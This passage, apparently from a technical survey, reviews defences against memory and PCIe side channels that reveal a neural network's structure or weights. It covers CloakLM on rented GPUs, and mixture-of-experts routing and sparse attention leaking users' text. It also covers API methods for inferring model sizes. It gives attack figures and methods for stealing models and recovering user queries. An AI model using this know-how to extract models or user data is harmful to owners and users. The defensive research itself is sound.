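| Defence | What the owner needs to control | Reported overhead | What an observer can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | The network, its compiler and a similar GPU for tuning | 2% more running time for ResNet-18, 37% on average in a later test | The disguised network |
| ReDLock | The network | About double the running time | The disguised network |
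| ObfuNAS | The network | Up to 50% more calculations | The disguised network |
| Compiler optimisation | The compiler | Tuning time only | The real network, running unfamiliar code |
| AdvProtego | A second program on the same GPU | 0.09% more running time | The real traffic with small additions |
| Liu and colleagues' three-part defence | The accelerator or memory controller | 4% to 39% more memory accesses on average | The number of layers, their approximate sizes and the timing |
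| Path ORAM | The memory controller | 168 block transfers per request in the earlier example | The number and timing of requests |

Changing the network gives some protection wherever the observer is. A widened layer takes more calculations, uses more of the cache and draws more power, so an observer measuring any of these sees the disguised layer. A defence in the memory controller affects only the traffic that passes through it. However, ORAM's guarantee covers every pattern of addresses and does not depend on which classifier the attacker uses, and none of the software defences has a comparable proof.

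A software disguise also reveals roughly how much work the original network does. If the owner lets the disguise add at most 2 per cent to the running time, an observer who knows this limit can work out the original running time to within about 2 per cent. A higher limit would hide it better, but the extra work would slow every run.

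## What carries over to large language models on rented GPUs?

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far on image classifiers. Large language models use memory differently, and many owners run them on rented GPUs that they cannot modify. A 2026 system called CloakLM brings versions of shuffling, address randomisation and dummy accesses to these GPUs with little loss of speed. It uses them to make copied weights hard to reassemble and does not try to hide the model's structure. Some newer language models read different parts of memory depending on the user's text, so their memory traces can reveal information about that text as well as about the model.

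### One block, repeated many times

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most of these models are stacks of similar blocks. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, describe such a model mainly by its depth L, the number of blocks, and its hidden dimension d, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Leaving out a very small term, they estimate the total number of weights as

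P = 2Vd + L(2 + 2k + 3f)d²

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and k and f are proportions that describe the inside of a block. For Llama 3 8B, d is 4,096, L is 32, k is 1/4 and f is 3.5. Each block therefore has 13 × 4,096² weights, or about 218 million, and the 32 blocks have about 7 billion. The vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens adds another billion.

This repetition leaves an observer much less to work out. If the hidden dimension is a multiple of 128 between 1,024 and 16,384, and the depth is between 16 and 128, there are fewer than 14,000 combinations. Liu and colleagues' shuffling defence left vast numbers of candidates because each layer could have a different size. With equal blocks, an observer could count them and divide the total traffic by that number, so not knowing the exact boundaries would matter very little.

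The weights also cross the PCIe link only once, when the service starts. Jain and colleagues measured a peak of 6 GB per second during loading, on a link that can carry 32 GB per second. During normal running, most of the link's capacity is unused. The repeated reads that the earlier attacks exploited now take place between the GPU and its own memory, which is inside the same package if the GPU uses HBM.

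Those reads also limit the model's speed. At each step, a dense model reads nearly all its weights, about 16 GB for Llama 3.1 8B. Dummy reads of GPU memory would slow the model almost in proportion, while dummy traffic on the idle PCIe link would slow it very little, so CloakLM puts its dummy traffic there.

### CloakLM's three tiers

CloakLM consists of about 300 lines of code added to PyTorch, a library for running neural networks, and vLLM, a program for serving language models. It relies on the GPU's translation of virtual addresses, which programs use, into physical addresses, which identify locations in memory. Software can therefore move data to a new physical location and update the translation without changing the model's code.

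| Tier | What it does | When | Closest older technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe congestion | Fills idle capacity on the link with harmless reads and writes | During loading and normal running | Dummy accesses |
| Layer shuffling | Loads the layers in random order, so their virtual addresses no longer follow the model's order | Once, during loading | Shuffling |
| Page remapping | Scatters the weights over physical memory in 2 MB pages | During loading, then periodically | Address randomisation |

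The older defences assume that an observer sees addresses but cannot read the encrypted data. CloakLM assumes almost the opposite, that the attacker can read the weights but has no record of which page belongs where. Its shuffles mainly have to confuse someone who has copied the memory's contents, and Jain and colleagues do not claim that the shuffles are oblivious.

They tested it on Nvidia L40S GPUs with three models, one of them in two set-ups. The middle columns show how much of the virtual address space was backed by neighbouring physical pages:

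| Model | GPUs | Ordinary layout | CloakLM | Time for one shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 91.41% | 2.38% | 1.58 seconds |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1 | 95.57% | 1.57% | 1.61 seconds |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2 | Not reported | Not reported | 2.81 seconds |
| Qwen 3 30B, mixture of experts | 2 | Not reported | Not reported | 2.95 seconds |

Jain and colleagues expect similar falls on two GPUs, because each GPU shuffles its own memory independently.

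In all four set-ups, the only measurable slowdown during normal running came from the shuffles. Performance stayed stable with one shuffle every 1,500 steps (the paper also gives 1,000) and fell when shuffles were more frequent. A 1.58-second shuffle every 1,500 steps adds an average of about a millisecond per step. The L40S can read 864 GB per second, so a step that reads 16 GB takes at least 18.5 milliseconds, and the shuffles would lengthen it by at most about 6 per cent on average. A user whose request arrives during a shuffle might notice a longer wait.

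The PCIe traffic adds 9.1 seconds to loading for the 8B model, 16.1 seconds for the 14B model and 35.5 seconds for the 30B model. The paper gives the rate as about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but these figures fit that rate per billion parameters. The two rates are the same only if each weight takes up one byte. The delay is small for a service that may run for weeks.

The L40S uses GDDR6 memory, which sits on the circuit board outside the GPU's package, though Jain and colleagues describe the card's memory as HBM. Scattering 2 MB pages may add just as little overhead on a GPU with HBM, but their tests do not establish that.

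### Putting the pages back together

In the main security test, the attacker has already copied the GPU's memory, knows the model's architecture, and has an input with its correct output for checking the result. Jain and colleagues tried different arrangements of the copied pages until the model gave the right output. They rebuilt 11 GB of a Llama model, or 16 layers, in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it.

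The second result is expected from simple arithmetic, since a 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. But this number matters only if the attacker has to search blindly, as with the candidate counts for earlier defences. The copied weights are not encrypted, and the test did not include an attacker who used their values to narrow the search.

Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They would consider CloakLM a success if rebuilding a model took more effort than training an equivalent one. An eight-hour test is much too short to show this, since by their account training a leading model takes months of engineering and millions of dollars.

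The PCIe test is weaker evidence about language models. Jain and colleagues did not have the hardware to intercept the link, so they recorded transfers in software and generated the traffic an observer would have seen. They tested a small convolutional network that sorts inputs into two classes. Without a defence, the reconstructed network was about 90 per cent accurate. Layer shuffling alone reduced this to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. They expected the extra PCIe traffic to help further but gave no separate accuracy figure.

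In a separate measurement, copying 48 GB from the GPU took 45 seconds without the extra traffic and more than eight minutes with it. The slowdown could make page remapping more effective. At about 20 milliseconds per step, 1,500 steps take half a minute, so an eight-minute copy would span about 16 layouts. Jain and colleagues did not test the two defences together in this way.

CloakLM depends on a trusted host, including its operating system, hypervisor and GPU drivers, because the serving software tracks where each page is. A cloud provider that took control of this software could read the layout. Confidential computing is meant to keep the provider out, so an owner who distrusts the provider would need it as well as CloakLM.

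CloakLM was not designed to hide the model's structure. Loading 32 equal blocks in a random order doesn't change their number or size, so someone who could pick out the transfers might count and measure them, although the extra PCIe traffic could make this harder. Jain and colleagues assume their attacker knows the architecture, because earlier research shows that observers can often infer it.

### The attack CloakLM cites

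*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack involving Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, which divides one GPU among several tenants and is supposed to give each a separate path through the memory system. Zhang and colleagues found that the tenants still share the last level of the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations. Jain and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that an outside host with a modified driver can quickly copy a GPU's memory over the idle PCIe link, but the paper does not describe that attack.

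Two cooperating programs can use the shared buffer to pass data from one tenant to another. One of them must already be running inside the victim's workload, perhaps hidden in machine-learning software. The channel carries up to 31 kilobits per second, so sending the 16 GB of weights in an 8B model would take about 48 days.

The appendix to TunneLs describes a fast way to copy GPU memory over PCIe, but Zhang and colleagues built it to study GPUs they controlled. It required a modified driver for the GPU being copied, and CloakLM assumes that this driver can be trusted. TunneLs is therefore not evidence that an outsider can obtain the copy that CloakLM is meant to scramble. An attacker might still get one through physical access or another security flaw, and the results on reassembling the pages do not depend on how the attacker got them.

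The TunneLs findings matter more to tenants who share a GPU. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues could always tell which of six machine-learning frameworks another tenant was using. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, reports another side channel, this one across MIG's divided cache.

### When memory accesses depend on the text

The memory trace of a mixture-of-experts model depends on the input, unlike that of a dense network. In each layer, a router chooses a few sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Each expert's weights have their own place in memory, so the addresses the GPU reads can reveal which experts the router chose. They can also reveal part of the model's structure, such as how many experts there are and how many each token uses.

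Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much these choices reveal about the text. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers that chooses 4 of 32 experts in each layer for each token. Each layer has 35,960 possible combinations, so its choice carries at most about 15 bits, and all 24 layers together carry at most 363 bits. The router picks some combinations more often than others, which lowers the limit to about 206 bits. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits.

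A trained decoder that saw only the model's choices of experts correctly recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages of web text. A simpler decoder that looked at each token separately recovered 63.1 per cent. Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker had the complete record of choices for each token, and they trained the decoders on the same model. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that memory and other side channels can reveal which experts a model uses.

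A busy server may be harder to observe because it processes tokens from many users together. If 32 tokens each used 4 of 32 experts, chosen uniformly at random, the GPU would read about 98.6 per cent of the experts in every layer. The list of addresses would then reveal little about any one token, although the amount of work each expert does might still vary. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test such mixed traffic.

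They suggest several defences, including balancing memory accesses, adding dummy calculations and periodically rearranging the experts, but they did not measure the overhead. Reading all 32 experts for every token would completely hide which ones the model chose. For a single token, it would also multiply the traffic for expert weights by eight and remove much of the benefit of using experts. Rearranging the experts would add less overhead, but an observer could still see the model return to the same expert between rearrangements. An oblivious shuffle has the same weakness. TENNOR's fixed order avoids it, but TENNOR is far too slow for a chatbot.

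Sparse attention creates a similar problem. A language model stores data about earlier tokens in a key-value cache and normally reads all of it to produce each new token. This is slow for long texts, so some systems read only the entries that seem most relevant. The pages of GPU memory they read therefore depend on what the user wrote and what the model is writing.

*SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed that another program on the same undivided GPU can detect traces of these reads. On average, the researchers identified attributes of a user's query, such as a type of illness or an age group, 90.9 per cent of the time. They also recovered 87.3 per cent of the tokens in the model's replies, choosing from a limited set prepared for each task. The tests used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and assumed that every request began with the same publicly known instructions. A service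 that varied those instructions, or gave each customer a separate GPU, would be harder to attack.

Chen and colleagues also tested random noise as a defence. They replaced some of the entries that the model had selected with random ones, which made the reads less informative but also took away information that the model needed. These are the results on financial questions when they replaced 30 per cent of the entries. ROUGE measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer:

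| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | ROUGE before | ROUGE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 89.45% | 76.17% | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 90.12% | 72.68% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.23% | 75.98% | 0.42 | 0.26 |

This is a poor trade-off, because the answers became much worse while the attack still succeeded about three times in four. Dummy reads would not harm the answers, since the model could ignore the extra data, but they would slow the model down. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model selects 10 per cent of the prompt's tokens. Hiding that choice completely by reading the whole prompt would take ten times as many reads and defeat the purpose of sparse attention.

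CloakLM does not solve this problem, because it scatters the weights, not the key-value cache. Dividing the GPU between tenants should help if the division covers the TLB as well as the hardware cache. Confidential computing does not remove the dependence on the text either, and Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during text generation among its open problems.

### How much of the structure is still secret?

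The owner of a language model may have little structure left to hide. Open models such as Llama and Qwen have published designs, but Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers still do not publish theirs. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding GPT-4's design. People are particularly interested in parameter counts because they use them to judge a model's capabilities and costs. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates minimum sizes for closed models using only the text they produce.

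Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found the hidden dimensions of several OpenAI models using only the outputs of a public programming interface (API) (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Google and OpenAI then restricted the combination of API features the method used. According to the researchers' blog post of the same title (2024), the restrictions made the method considerably more expensive but did not rule it out.

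Ellis and colleagues found that rougher estimates are still possible through the more restricted APIs now in common use. Their method combines the probability of each token produced with the model's response time. On 32 open models, estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23 per cent on average. They were exact for four models and within 10 per cent for 12. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and total size were each off by about 53 per cent on average, even when the hidden dimension was already known.

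Those estimates also required 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, with a median of about 400 billion per model. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, and a provider would probably notice so much unusual traffic. The researchers tested only models they ran themselves, with at most 30 billion parameters, so the accuracy on a large commercial service is unknown.

A competitor would still learn more from an exact memory trace than from these estimates, but for a conventional model the difference may be small. If the true hidden dimension is 4,096, an estimate within 23 per cent falls between about 3,150 and 5,040, a range that contains only 15 multiples of 128. A defence that hid the memory trace perfectly would protect the choice among roughly that many values, which is about four bits of information.

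Hiding the memory accesses would protect much more in a model with an unusual design. The size estimates assume that every block follows Llama's pattern, and they do not reveal how many experts a model has, how it routes tokens between them, or how its attention differs from standard attention. A competitor might learn some of this from a memory trace.
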